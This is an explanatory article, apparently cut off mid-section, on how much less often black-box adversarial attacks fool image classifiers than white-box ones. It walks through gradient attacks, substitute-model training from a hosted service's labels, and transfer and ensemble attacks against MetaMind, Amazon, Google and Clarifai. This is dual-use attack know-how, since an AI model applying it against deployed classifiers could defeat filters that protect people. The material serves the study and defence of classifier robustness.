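# The gap between black-box and white-box attack success on deployed image classifiers

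## What attackers can see, and how the gap is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on pictures that people have labelled. The network computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score.

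An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong, though a person sees hardly any difference. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) mentions early cases against spam filters in 2004 and dates an effective method for neural networks to 2013, when two groups found it independently. Both groups could inspect the whole model, so theirs were white-box attacks, which use the target model's weights and gradients (the gradient is explained below). People who attack a commercial service rarely have either. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the target's outputs and usually succeeds less often. The gap is the difference between the white-box and black-box success rates.

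### Budgets and goals

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files typically store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255. An attacker who could change these numbers without limit could replace the picture with a different one, so studies set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

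An L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows all 150,528 numbers in a picture to move at once, each by up to 4 of the 255 steps. If they all move by the full 4 steps, the change has an L2 length of about 6.1. An L2 budget of 3 could move every number by about 2 steps, or move nine numbers from 0 to 255 and leave the rest unchanged. The same L2 budget allows a smaller average change per number in a larger picture, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) converts it into a mean squared error, which is the squared budget divided by the count of numbers in the picture.

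Budgets differ a good deal between studies. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) complain that researchers still test new black-box attacks with large budgets on undefended models. They use the 4/255 budget from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. A benchmark of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allows 16/255, so the success rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

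The attacker's goal also matters. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, an untargeted attack can succeed through an error as trivial as labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore consider targeted attacks the more meaningful test on ImageNet in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

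### Two methods that use gradients

The simplest white-box attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method makes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights and $\varepsilon$ the L-infinity budget. The loss $L$ rises as the classifier's score for the true label falls relative to the others. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the picture, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. The method keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

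Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. If there are $n$ numbers and the weights have average size $m$, moving each number by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though each number changes very little. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their expected effect is zero. With weights of equal size, the typical random shift is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 388 times smaller for the picture above. A noise control uses this difference by measuring the error rate under random perturbations of the same size as the attack's. Comparing that rate with the error rate under attack shows how many errors are due to the attack method.

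Projected gradient descent repeats the step. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and then iterates

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any number that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Each round computes the gradient afresh at the new point, so the attack can follow a curve that a single step would miss. Wang and colleagues' figures show how much this is worth. Against ResNet-50, a widely used network, the single step succeeded on 49.2% of pictures. Ten steps of 1.6/255, within the same total budget and without the random start, succeeded on 99.6%.

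Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, runs the picture through the network, keeps each layer's intermediate results and works backwards from the loss to the pixels. One backward pass yields all 150,528 slopes. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate a slope by changing one number slightly and querying again, but doing that for every number takes about 150,000 queries for a single step. This method fails if the service returns only a label, because such a small change almost never alters the label.

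### The scale of access

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about it and can at most send it queries. "Gray-box" attackers fall in between. A finer scale is more useful for measuring the gap. The scale below follows *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, with full access added at the top.

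| What the attacker sees | Example | Attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model anyone can download | Gradient methods, and everything below |
| Scores for all classes | A model sealed in a secure enclave on the attacker's own machine | Query attacks that use scores |
| Scores for a few classes | Google Cloud Vision; Clarifai, with at most 200 classes | Query attacks adapted to missing scores |
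| The label only | A face matcher that answers "match" or "no match" | Query attacks that use labels |
| Nothing before the final attempt | A filter the attacker cannot test against | Transfer attacks |

A query attack improves the picture by repeatedly querying the target and using its output. It occupies the three middle rows, and it tends to need more queries when each output contains less information. Real services also charge for queries or limit their rate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, therefore treated a cap on queries as a separate restriction, alongside partial scores and bare labels. Studies usually express the cap as a query budget per picture. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes the convention that an attack fails if it exceeds this budget. A query attack's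 success rate means little without the budget. Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries in one of their comparisons, whereas NIST reports that recent techniques can succeed with fewer than 1,000.

A transfer attack builds its adversarial image without querying the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and hopes that the resulting image also fools the target. Some attacks combine transfer with queries, for instance by starting a query attack from an image made on a surrogate, or by using the target's outputs to improve the surrogate.

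Attackers in the bottom row also differ in what they know about the training data. According to Suya and colleagues, the most studied setting is one where the surrogate is trained on the same data as the target or on very similar data. For a commercial service, it is realistic to assume that the attacker's data do not overlap with the vendor's at all. The survey also found only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, designed specifically for interfaces that return scores for only a few classes, as most commercial ones do. For both reasons, published black-box success rates on open models may be a poor guide to success rates on commercial services.

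### Success rate, gap and retained share

The attack success rate is the share of attacked pictures on which the attack reaches its goal. Which pictures count is less obvious than it sounds. For untargeted attacks *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack, and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) adopts the same formula:

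$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{pictures right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{pictures right before the attack}}$$

Other researchers divide the number of successes by all pictures. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial picture that the classifier labels incorrectly. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all test samples. Djilani and colleagues count every picture whose predicted label changes, even from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that such definitions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the perturbations are small. However, many ImageNet classifiers are not accurate enough for this to hold.

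With a white-box rate $W$ and a black-box rate $B$ for the same model, pictures, goal and budget, two numbers describe the loss:

$$\text{gap} = W - B \qquad\qquad \text{retained share} = \frac{B}{W}$$

The gap is the white-box success rate, $W$, minus the black-box success rate, in percentage points. $W$ is the baseline and should come from a strong white-box attack. It helps to report $W$ alongside the gap. Falls from 95% to 85% and from 20% to 10% are both gaps of 10 points, but the black-box attacker retains 89% of the white-box success in the first case and 50% in the second.

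Results from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how attack success rates depend on the denominator. They attacked an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attacks, using 1,000 pictures and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The classifier labelled 634 pictures correctly before any attack. It still labelled 276 correctly after AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. After the black-box attack alone, it labelled 468 correctly. That attack, Square, is a query attack that has access to all the scores. These results give the following rates under three ways of counting.

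| Pictures counted | White-box rate | Black-box rate | Gap (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 634 classified correctly before the attack | 56.5% | 26.2% | 30.3 | 46% |
| All 1,000, with only new errors as successes | 35.8% | 16.6% | 19.2 | 46% |
| All 1,000, with every wrong label as a success | 72.4% | 53.2% | 19.2 | 73% |

In the last row, an attacker who changes nothing is credited with success on 36.6% of the pictures, because the target already gets them wrong. Counting these pictures for both attacks makes the black-box attack look much closer to the white-box one than it is. The first row doesn't have this problem. Dividing by all pictures does no harm if the evaluator has first removed those that the target gets wrong, but results on a target with modest accuracy need checking. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, four attacks whose success on the undefended network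 VGG-16 ranges from 36.5% to 66.5% all score between 39.7% and 40.8% on one defended model. That is about what one would expect if the defended model made most of its errors before the attack.

### Why the best white-box rate cannot be lower

An attacker who has the model's weights can also run every black-box attack. He can query his own copy and ignore its gradients, discard every score except the top one, or train a surrogate and transfer attacks from it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe white-box attacks as a "strict super-set" of black-box attacks, and conclude that robustness against white-box attacks implies robustness against black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

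The argument works picture by picture. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on picture $x$ within the budget and 0 otherwise, and credit each attacker with a picture if any attack open to him succeeds on it. Then

$$W = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \max_{a \in \text{white}} s_a(x) \;\ge\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \max_{a \in \text{black}} s_a(x) = B$$

because the black-box attacks are all on the white-box list, and a maximum over a longer list cannot be smaller.

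The inequality holds under conditions that published comparisons do not always meet. Both rates must refer to the same complete system, including any resizing or filtering before the network, and to the same pictures, goal, norm, budget and definition of success. The white-box attacker also needs at least the computing time, surrogates and outside data that the black-box attacker has. If the target makes random choices while classifying, even a white-box attacker knows only their distribution, as Athalye and colleagues specify. The inequality then concerns average success over many runs, because the black-box attacker may do better by chance in a single run.

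Most importantly, the argument applies to the best possible attack, but studies measure particular ones. AutoAttack's success rate can't fall below that of the black-box attack it includes, because it counts an image as soon as any of its four attacks succeeds. Without such a combination, the measured gap can be negative. In Croce and Hein's tests of one classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, the best of the three white-box attacks succeeded on 59.2% of the images the classifier had initially got right. Another white-box attack succeeded on none, and the black-box attack succeeded on 74.2%. An evaluator who measured white-box success with only the best of the three would have reported a gap of minus 15 points. All four attacks together succeeded on 76.7%, which makes the gap 2.5 points. Such reversals usually happen because the classifier's gradients are masked, which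 can make a white-box attack fail even though adversarial examples exist.

The same thing happens at lower levels of access. Suya and colleagues built a targeted attack for an attacker who sees only the top score, and it clearly beat the earlier one by Ilyas and colleagues. It still did worse than SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label. An attacker who sees a score can ignore it, so the extra information cannot have hurt. The result reflects how little work has gone into attacks that use only the top score.

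### Deployed models and the missing baseline

"Deployed" covers three situations. In the first, customers send a picture to a vendor's general service and receive labels from the vendor's own list. In the second, a customer uploads labelled pictures to a vendor's platform, which trains and hosts a classifier. The customer knows the training data and the labels, which may help in building a surrogate, but usually doesn't get the weights. In the third, the model ships inside a phone app, and the weights are stored on the user's device in some form.

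For the first two, an outsider can measure $B$ but not $W$, because backpropagation needs the weights and only the vendor has them. Even the denominator is hard to establish. Suya and colleagues report that Google's service uses tens of thousands of labels, so a researcher must first decide which answers count as correct for a given photograph. Studies of closed services therefore either omit the white-box baseline or replace it with something else.

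The easiest substitute for the target's white-box rate is the surrogate's own rate, which is the transfer attack's success on the model used to build the picture. Every transfer experiment can supply this rate, but it provides little information about the target. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, single-step pictures succeeded on 49.2% of attempts against ResNet-50, the surrogate, and 54.6% against VGG-16, the target. Subtracting the target's rate from the surrogate's gives a gap of minus 5.4 points. For ten-step pictures, the rates were 99.6% and 36.5%, which gives a gap of plus 63.1 points. The target is the same in both cases, and neither calculation includes its white-box rate.

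A better option is a replica, a model that the evaluator can open and has reason to think is the same as the target, or nearly so. Apps offer the best case. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) describes models in TFLite, a phone format in which the standard attack tools cannot compute gradients. Conversion software turned the unprotected models into PyTorch, a research format, and gradient attacks then worked on the converted copies. These copies have the target's own weights, so the success rate should be close to the real one as long as the conversion is accurate and the evaluator processes images the way the app does. The paper proposes scrambling the model before shipping, which made the conversion fail and so removed the baseline. If the evaluator has only guessed the architecture and trained a model on similar data, that model is a surrogate rather than a replica.

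The remaining option is an extracted copy. The evaluator sends the service many pictures, records the outputs and trains a model to reproduce them. NIST classes this model extraction as an attack in its own right, and Suya and colleagues expect progress in it to strengthen black-box attacks. The copy is a weak baseline because it can agree with the service on nearly all ordinary photographs and still differ from it on adversarial examples. The white-box success rate measured on the copy may therefore not match the service's.

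Sending the copy's adversarial examples back to the service tests the service itself, but the result is a transfer rate, which is another $B$. That rate still limits the gap, because $W$ lies between $B$ and 100%. If an attack succeeds on 60% of pictures, the gap is at most 40 points and the retained share is at least 60%, whatever the hidden weights are. If it succeeds on only 5%, the gap could be as large as 95 points and the retained share as low as 5%.

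## The first attacks on commercial services: MetaMind, Amazon, Google and Clarifai

An attacker who can query a hosted classifier can train a copy on its outputs, use gradients to attack the copy, and send the resulting images to the service. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, present the first practical attack of this kind on a hosted neural network. They attacked MetaMind, a start-up whose service trained networks on its customers' pictures. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the attack to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. None of the three companies released its models' weights, so the white-box success rate on those models remained unknown. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, measured black-box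 and white-box success rates on open networks, then sent some of the same images to Clarifai, a commercial service they knew almost nothing about.

### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot and colleagues call their surrogate a substitute. Training it is difficult because the attacker has no large labelled collection and can't make unlimited queries. A complete copy is out of the question: a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256^784 possible versions. Random noise was no use as query material either. When the researchers tried it, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target normally handles. They therefore start from a few real pictures and use the half-trained substitute to choose the next queries:

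1. The attacker collects a small set of suitable pictures, for example ten of each digit.
2. The attacker picks an architecture for the substitute. It is enough to know that the target classifies images.
3. The attacker sends every picture in the set to the target and records the label.
4. The attacker trains the substitute on these pictures and labels.
5. The attacker makes one new picture from each picture in the set, adds the new ones and goes back to step 3.

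The fifth step uses this formula:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\}$$

$S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, $F$ is the substitute and $O(x)$ is the target's label for picture $x$. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ has a row for each label and a column for each pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the substitute's score for that label changes as that pixel's value rises. The formula takes the row for the target's label and adds $\lambda$ times the sign of each entry to the corresponding pixel. In most of the experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.1.

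The calculation resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the new pictures are used to train the substitute, not to attack the target. Each is made by shifting an existing picture in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output, so the target's label for it is informative. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

A substitute trained this way can be a mediocre classifier and still be useful to the attacker, as long as its boundaries between labels run close to the target's. A picture pushed across a boundary in one model will then often cross it in the other. The researchers also conclude that the choice of architecture matters little, but their own figures cast some doubt on this. They attacked a digit classifier on their own machine using nine substitutes. Images made with substitutes that had convolutional layers, which apply the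 same small filters all over the picture, fooled the classifier 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 54% for substitutes without such layers. The best of the nine had the same architecture as the target, which an attacker normally can't arrange.

### MetaMind's digit classifier

For the MetaMind test, Papernot and colleagues opened an account and uploaded 50,000 pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture consists of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. After 36 hours of automated training, MetaMind reported an accuracy of 94.97%, measured on the tenth of the digits it had held back from training. The service answered queries with only a label.

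The researchers trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the substitutes classified 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly. They then ran the fast gradient sign method on each substitute, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and sent the altered digits to MetaMind. The service mislabelled 84.24% of the digits made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second.

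The researchers had chosen MetaMind's training data themselves, so a substitute started from MNIST digits might have benefited from its similarity to that data. Starting from home-made digits drawn on a trackpad lowered the attack's success rate by only 5.5 points. Accounting for digits that MetaMind already got wrong makes little difference either. If its error rate on unaltered test digits was also about 5%, the attack caused errors on at least 83.4% of the digits it had initially got right when the substitute started from MNIST, and at least 77.6% when it started from the home-made digits.

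Since no white-box rate can exceed 100%, the gap on this model was at most 16 points with the first substitute and 21 with the second. These gaps are small, but the budget was large. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, compared with 4 in the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and would be easy to see in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defend such budgets for MNIST because each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily.

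Transfer also fell steeply at smaller budgets. Adversarial examples from a substitute trained with the usual $\lambda$ fooled the digit classifier on the researchers' own machine for 85.22% of digits at a budget of 0.5, but only 22.35% at 0.25. A single figure such as 84.24% therefore applies only to the budget at which it was measured.

The attack was untargeted, so the attacker had little control over which wrong label the classifier gave. At a budget of 0.25, MetaMind's classifier labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. As the budget grew, it labelled most pictures as 4 or 8, regardless of the original digit. Nobody can repeat the test. According to The Next Web's *Salesforce buys deep learning startup MetaMind* (2016), Salesforce planned to shut the service down for free users on 4 May and for paying users on 4 June of that year.

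### Amazon and Google

The second paper used the same digits on two larger platforms. Amazon's automated training produced a classifier with 92.17% accuracy on the MNIST test set, and Google's reached 92%. Papernot and colleagues trained two kinds of substitute for each, a neural network and a logistic regression model. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each label and turns the sums into probabilities. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the digits produced with the logistic regression substitute after 800 queries, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%, again at a budget of 0.3.

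Two refinements made longer training more efficient. From the fourth round on, the attacker creates new pictures from only 400 randomly chosen ones instead of the whole set, so six rounds take 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. The attacker also reverses the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, because repeated steps in the same direction eventually push pixels out of the valid range.

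| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With the best substitute for each platform, the gap was at most 3.2 points on Amazon's model and 2.3 on Google's. Taken alone, these figures suggest that hiding the weights gives almost no protection, but Amazon's model was an unusually easy target. Papernot and colleagues eventually found in Amazon's documentation that the service trained a multinomial logistic regression, not a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues had already misled a shallow model of this type on 99.9% of MNIST digits, with full access and a smaller budget of 0.25. Although they attacked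 a different model, their result makes a white-box rate close to 100% on Amazon's classifier very likely.

Logistic regression models are also easy targets for transfer. When Papernot and colleagues trained five of them on separate parts of MNIST, adversarial digits made on one misled each of the others more than 94% of the time. The rate between neural networks could be as low as 49%. Amazon's small gap therefore mainly reflects how linear models behave and is a poor guide to services that run deep networks. Google didn't disclose its method, but its classifier was no easier to protect. When the researchers added adversarial digits to its training data, digits made on a new substitute still misled the retrained model 94.2% of the time after three rounds and every time after six.

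The three hosted classifiers belonged to the researchers' own accounts, so the attacks harmed no one, and the researchers informed the companies. As customers, however, they knew more than an outsider might. Liu and colleagues object that the attacker in the two papers controlled the training and test sets, although the model and the training process were hidden.

### Traffic signs and a first estimate of the gap

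To try the method on colour pictures, Papernot and colleagues trained a target on their own machine to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures of German traffic signs into 43 kinds. They built three substitutes from starting sets of 500 or 1,000 pictures. At a budget of 0.3, the single-step attack succeeded on more than 98.98% of pictures against the substitutes, and the target mislabelled between 64.24% and 69.03% of the same pictures. The success rate was therefore 30 to 36 points lower on the target, or roughly two thirds of the rate on the substitutes.

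The budget for traffic signs is in a different unit from the budget for digits. The researchers standardised the traffic signs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were a quarter of the full brightness range, this would be about 19 of the 255 steps. The traffic-sign rates are therefore not directly comparable with MetaMind's, even where the epsilon values match.

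The estimate also uses the substitutes' own rate as its baseline, which can be far from the target's white-box rate, as another of the paper's experiments shows. The researchers used adversarial training to defend a digit classifier, training it partly on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15, and then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The single-step attack succeeded on 94.91% of digits against an ordinary substitute, and the target mislabelled 38.54% of those digits. When the researchers computed the single step from the target's own gradients, the target mislabelled only 10.12%.

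The gap is 56 points if the baseline is the substitute's success rate and minus 28 points if it is the target's own single-step rate, but neither figure is right. A white-box attacker could also have used the transferred digits, so the true white-box rate was at least 38.54% and the gap was between zero and 61 points.

The traffic-sign target had no such defence, and the substitutes' rate was probably close to its real white-box rate. *ZOO* (2017), a paper about a query attack that also tested substitutes on undefended networks, provides evidence for this. Its white-box baseline, the Carlini and Wagner attack, searches for the smallest L2 change that works, and it succeeded every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

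| Images and goal | White-box attack | Substitute, single step | Substitute, Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong label | 100% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| MNIST, a chosen label | 100% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 100% | 76.1% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen label | 100% | 11.5% | 5.3% |

If the traffic-sign classifier was equally vulnerable, its gap was 31 to 36 points. In *ZOO*'s results, the better of the two substitute attacks leaves gaps of 59 and 24 points for untargeted attacks and 73 and 89 for targeted ones. However, the single-step attack had a budget of 0.4 and made much larger changes than the white-box attack, so the gaps would probably be wider at equal budgets.

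The results also vary considerably between laboratories. The 40.6% on MNIST comes from nearly the same setup that gave Papernot and colleagues 75.74% on their own digit classifier: 150 starting digits, the same $\lambda$, a budget of 0.4 and a substitute with the target's architecture. *ZOO* used five rounds instead of six, which hardly seems enough to explain the gap, so other details of the two networks and their training presumably matter too.

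### Five open networks, attacked from each other

Training a substitute from scratch becomes impractical for large photographs. According to *ZOO*, the substitute would need a capacity comparable to the target's, and training it would take an enormous number of extra queries. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using pretrained ImageNet networks as substitutes, without querying the target.

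They took five public networks: three versions of ResNet (with 50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and, for the targeted attacks, chose by hand a label far from the truth for each photograph. They ran an iterative gradient attack on each network and tested the resulting images on all five. Because each network was both a source and a target, its white-box success rate was available for the same photographs and the same goal, which the studies of hosted classifiers lack.

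The researchers measured distortion as the root mean square deviation (RMSD), the typical change in each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. It averaged about 23 in the main experiments, which is large, since an L-infinity budget of 16/255 would limit the RMSD to at most 16.

At that distortion, untargeted attacks succeeded on 100% of photographs against the source network and on 61% to 95% against the others. The average over the 20 pairs was about 80%, a gap of about 20 points. Targeted attacks also succeeded on 100% against the source, but the other networks gave the chosen label to only 0% to 4% of the images, a gap of at least 96 points.

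As a control, random noise of about the same RMSD as the untargeted attacks caused errors on 14% to 33% of photographs, depending on the network. Some of the transferred images would therefore have misled their targets even without the surrogate's gradients, though clearly not most of them. In another run with a much lower RMSD, between 1.2 and 1.6, the white-box rate was still 100%, but no more than 16% of the images misled another network. With the same networks and photographs, the untargeted gap was thus at least 84 points at the small distortion and between 5 and 39 points at the large one.

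Distortion probably also explains part of the difference between these figures and more recent ones. Images made on ResNet-50 misled VGG-16 in 79% of cases here, but in 36.5% of cases in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which allowed distortion of up to 16/255.

The measured gap depends on the choice of white-box attack as well. Liu and colleagues also tried a targeted attack that takes a single step along the gradient. It produced the chosen label on only 1% of photographs against the network that supplied the gradient, and on at most 2% against any other. An evaluator who used this attack as the baseline would have found practically no gap between white-box and black-box targeted attacks.

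### Why the chosen label does not carry over

Liu and colleagues compared the networks' gradients for the same photographs. The cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a linear approximation with a cosine of 0.02, a step along another network's gradient raises the target's loss only a fiftieth as much as an equal step along the target's own gradient. This fits the finding that tiny changes were enough for white-box attacks but rarely transferred.

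Papernot and colleagues had found a strong correlation between the gradient signs of their substitutes and those of their digit classifier, and proposed this as the reason adversarial images transfer. This explanation is limited, because untargeted adversarial images still transfer between large ImageNet networks, where the correlation is much weaker.

Maps of the labels around a photograph give a partial answer. The researchers varied one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction at right angles to it. In every network, the correct label covered a fairly small region around the original, and these regions largely coincided. An image that moves far enough out of one network's region will therefore usually have left the others' too. The networks disagree about the labels further out, so they may each give the image a different wrong label.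 No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on its map, so most target labels could not be reached in that plane.

When untargeted images made on VGG-16 misled two networks, however, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. That is far more than chance, given 999 possible wrong labels, but it doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular label.

In the later paper *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon also write that targeted adversarial examples tend to transfer less well between architectures than untargeted ones.

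### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which misleads several networks is more likely to mislead one more. Their ensemble attack looks for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

Here $p_i(x')$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen label, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of these probabilities. The first term falls as this average rises, and the second penalises the distance $d$ from the original photograph $x$. In practice the researchers used equal weights and set $\lambda$ to zero, so the step size controlled the distortion.

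The objective rewards a high average probability for the chosen label, even if some surrogates give it a low one. If three of four surrogates give the label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the objective's first term is already down to 0.29. This is why the attack didn't always succeed on its own surrogates, which assigned the chosen label to between 63% and 99% of the images.

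The researchers built images on four of the networks and tested them on the fifth, rotating which network was left out. The fifth network gave the chosen label to 46% of the images when it was ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The ResNets were fooled most often, perhaps because the other two ResNets were always among the four networks used to build the images. An attacker on a closed service can't count on having a network similar to the target, so the rates for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet may better indicate how often such an attack would succeed.

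| Goal | Surrogates | Average RMSD | White-box rate | Transfer rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | One | about 23 | 100% | 61–95% | 5–39 |
| Any wrong label | Four | about 17 | 100% | 94–100% | 0–6 |
| A chosen label | One | about 23 | 100% | 0–4% | 96–100 |
| A chosen label | Four | about 31 | 100% | 11–46% | 54–89 |

The white-box rates in the table come from images with the same or less distortion, so a white-box attacker could reach them in every row. With four surrogates, the untargeted gap nearly disappeared, even though the images were less distorted than before. The targeted gap shrank but stayed above 50 points for every network.

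### Clarifai

Clarifai's general service was a more realistic target than the hosted digit classifiers. Liu and colleagues didn't know its architecture or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They describe their test as the first to document both untargeted and targeted success against such a service. Measurements on four cloud platforms followed.

The researchers first submitted the 100 original photographs and judged all the returned labels correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images, 100 for each combination of goal (untargeted or targeted) and surrogate (VGG-16 alone or an ensemble of every network except ResNet-152). They report only that most of the untargeted images misled the service. Among the targeted images, 57% of those built on VGG-16 received labels irrelevant to the photograph, and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. The shares were 76% and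 18% for those built on the ensemble.

The ensemble may not be the only reason for the two increases, because its images were also more distorted, with an average RMSD of about 31 compared with 24 for the VGG-16 images. In the random-noise tests on the open networks, error rates rose by between 10 and 22 points when the RMSD of the noise increased from 23.6 to 32.3. Irrelevant labels on Clarifai increased by 19 points, so the extra distortion might account for much of that increase. Sending noisy photographs to Clarifai would have settled the question, but nobody did so.

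The increase from 2% to 18% is better evidence for the ensemble, because more distortion alone doesn't seem to make a network output a particular label. When Liu and colleagues repeated the targeted attack from single surrogates with the RMSD raised to about 31, the other networks still gave the chosen label to no more than 5% of the images, and random noise never produced that label.

Each condition had 100 images, so all of these percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 27% for the 18% figure and 1% to 7% for the 2% figure. For irrelevant labels, the intervals are 47% to 66% for VGG-16 and 67% to 83% for the ensemble.

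The counts also depend on judgement, since Clarifai returned several labels for each image and few of them matched an ImageNet label exactly. Some results clearly fit the target, such as "sea seal" and "ocean" for a pug altered towards "sea lion", or "Buddha" and "temple" for a rose hip altered towards "stupa", a Buddhist shrine. Others are debatable, such as "bird", "texture" and "animal" for broccoli altered towards "hamster". The researchers describe their measure as subjective, so another team might count such cases differently.

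Even by this generous standard, the targeted attack succeeded less often on Clarifai than on an open network. ResNet-152 gave exactly the chosen label to 38% of the ensemble images, while Clarifai gave a label close to it to 18% of them. If a white-box attack on Clarifai would have succeeded every time, as it did on all five open networks, the service's secrecy lowered the attacker's success rate by about 82 percentage points when the label had to be close to the chosen one, and by about 24 when any irrelevant label would do.

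## Estimating gradients by queries: Google Cloud Vision

Adversarial images built on one surrogate almost never made another network predict the attacker's chosen label. An attacker who can query the target many times doesn't need a surrogate, because they can estimate the target's gradient from its scores and use it in an ordinary white-box method.

### From scores to slopes

The most direct way is finite differences. The attacker raises one number in the picture by a small amount $h$ and queries the target, then lowers it by $h$ and queries again:

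$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

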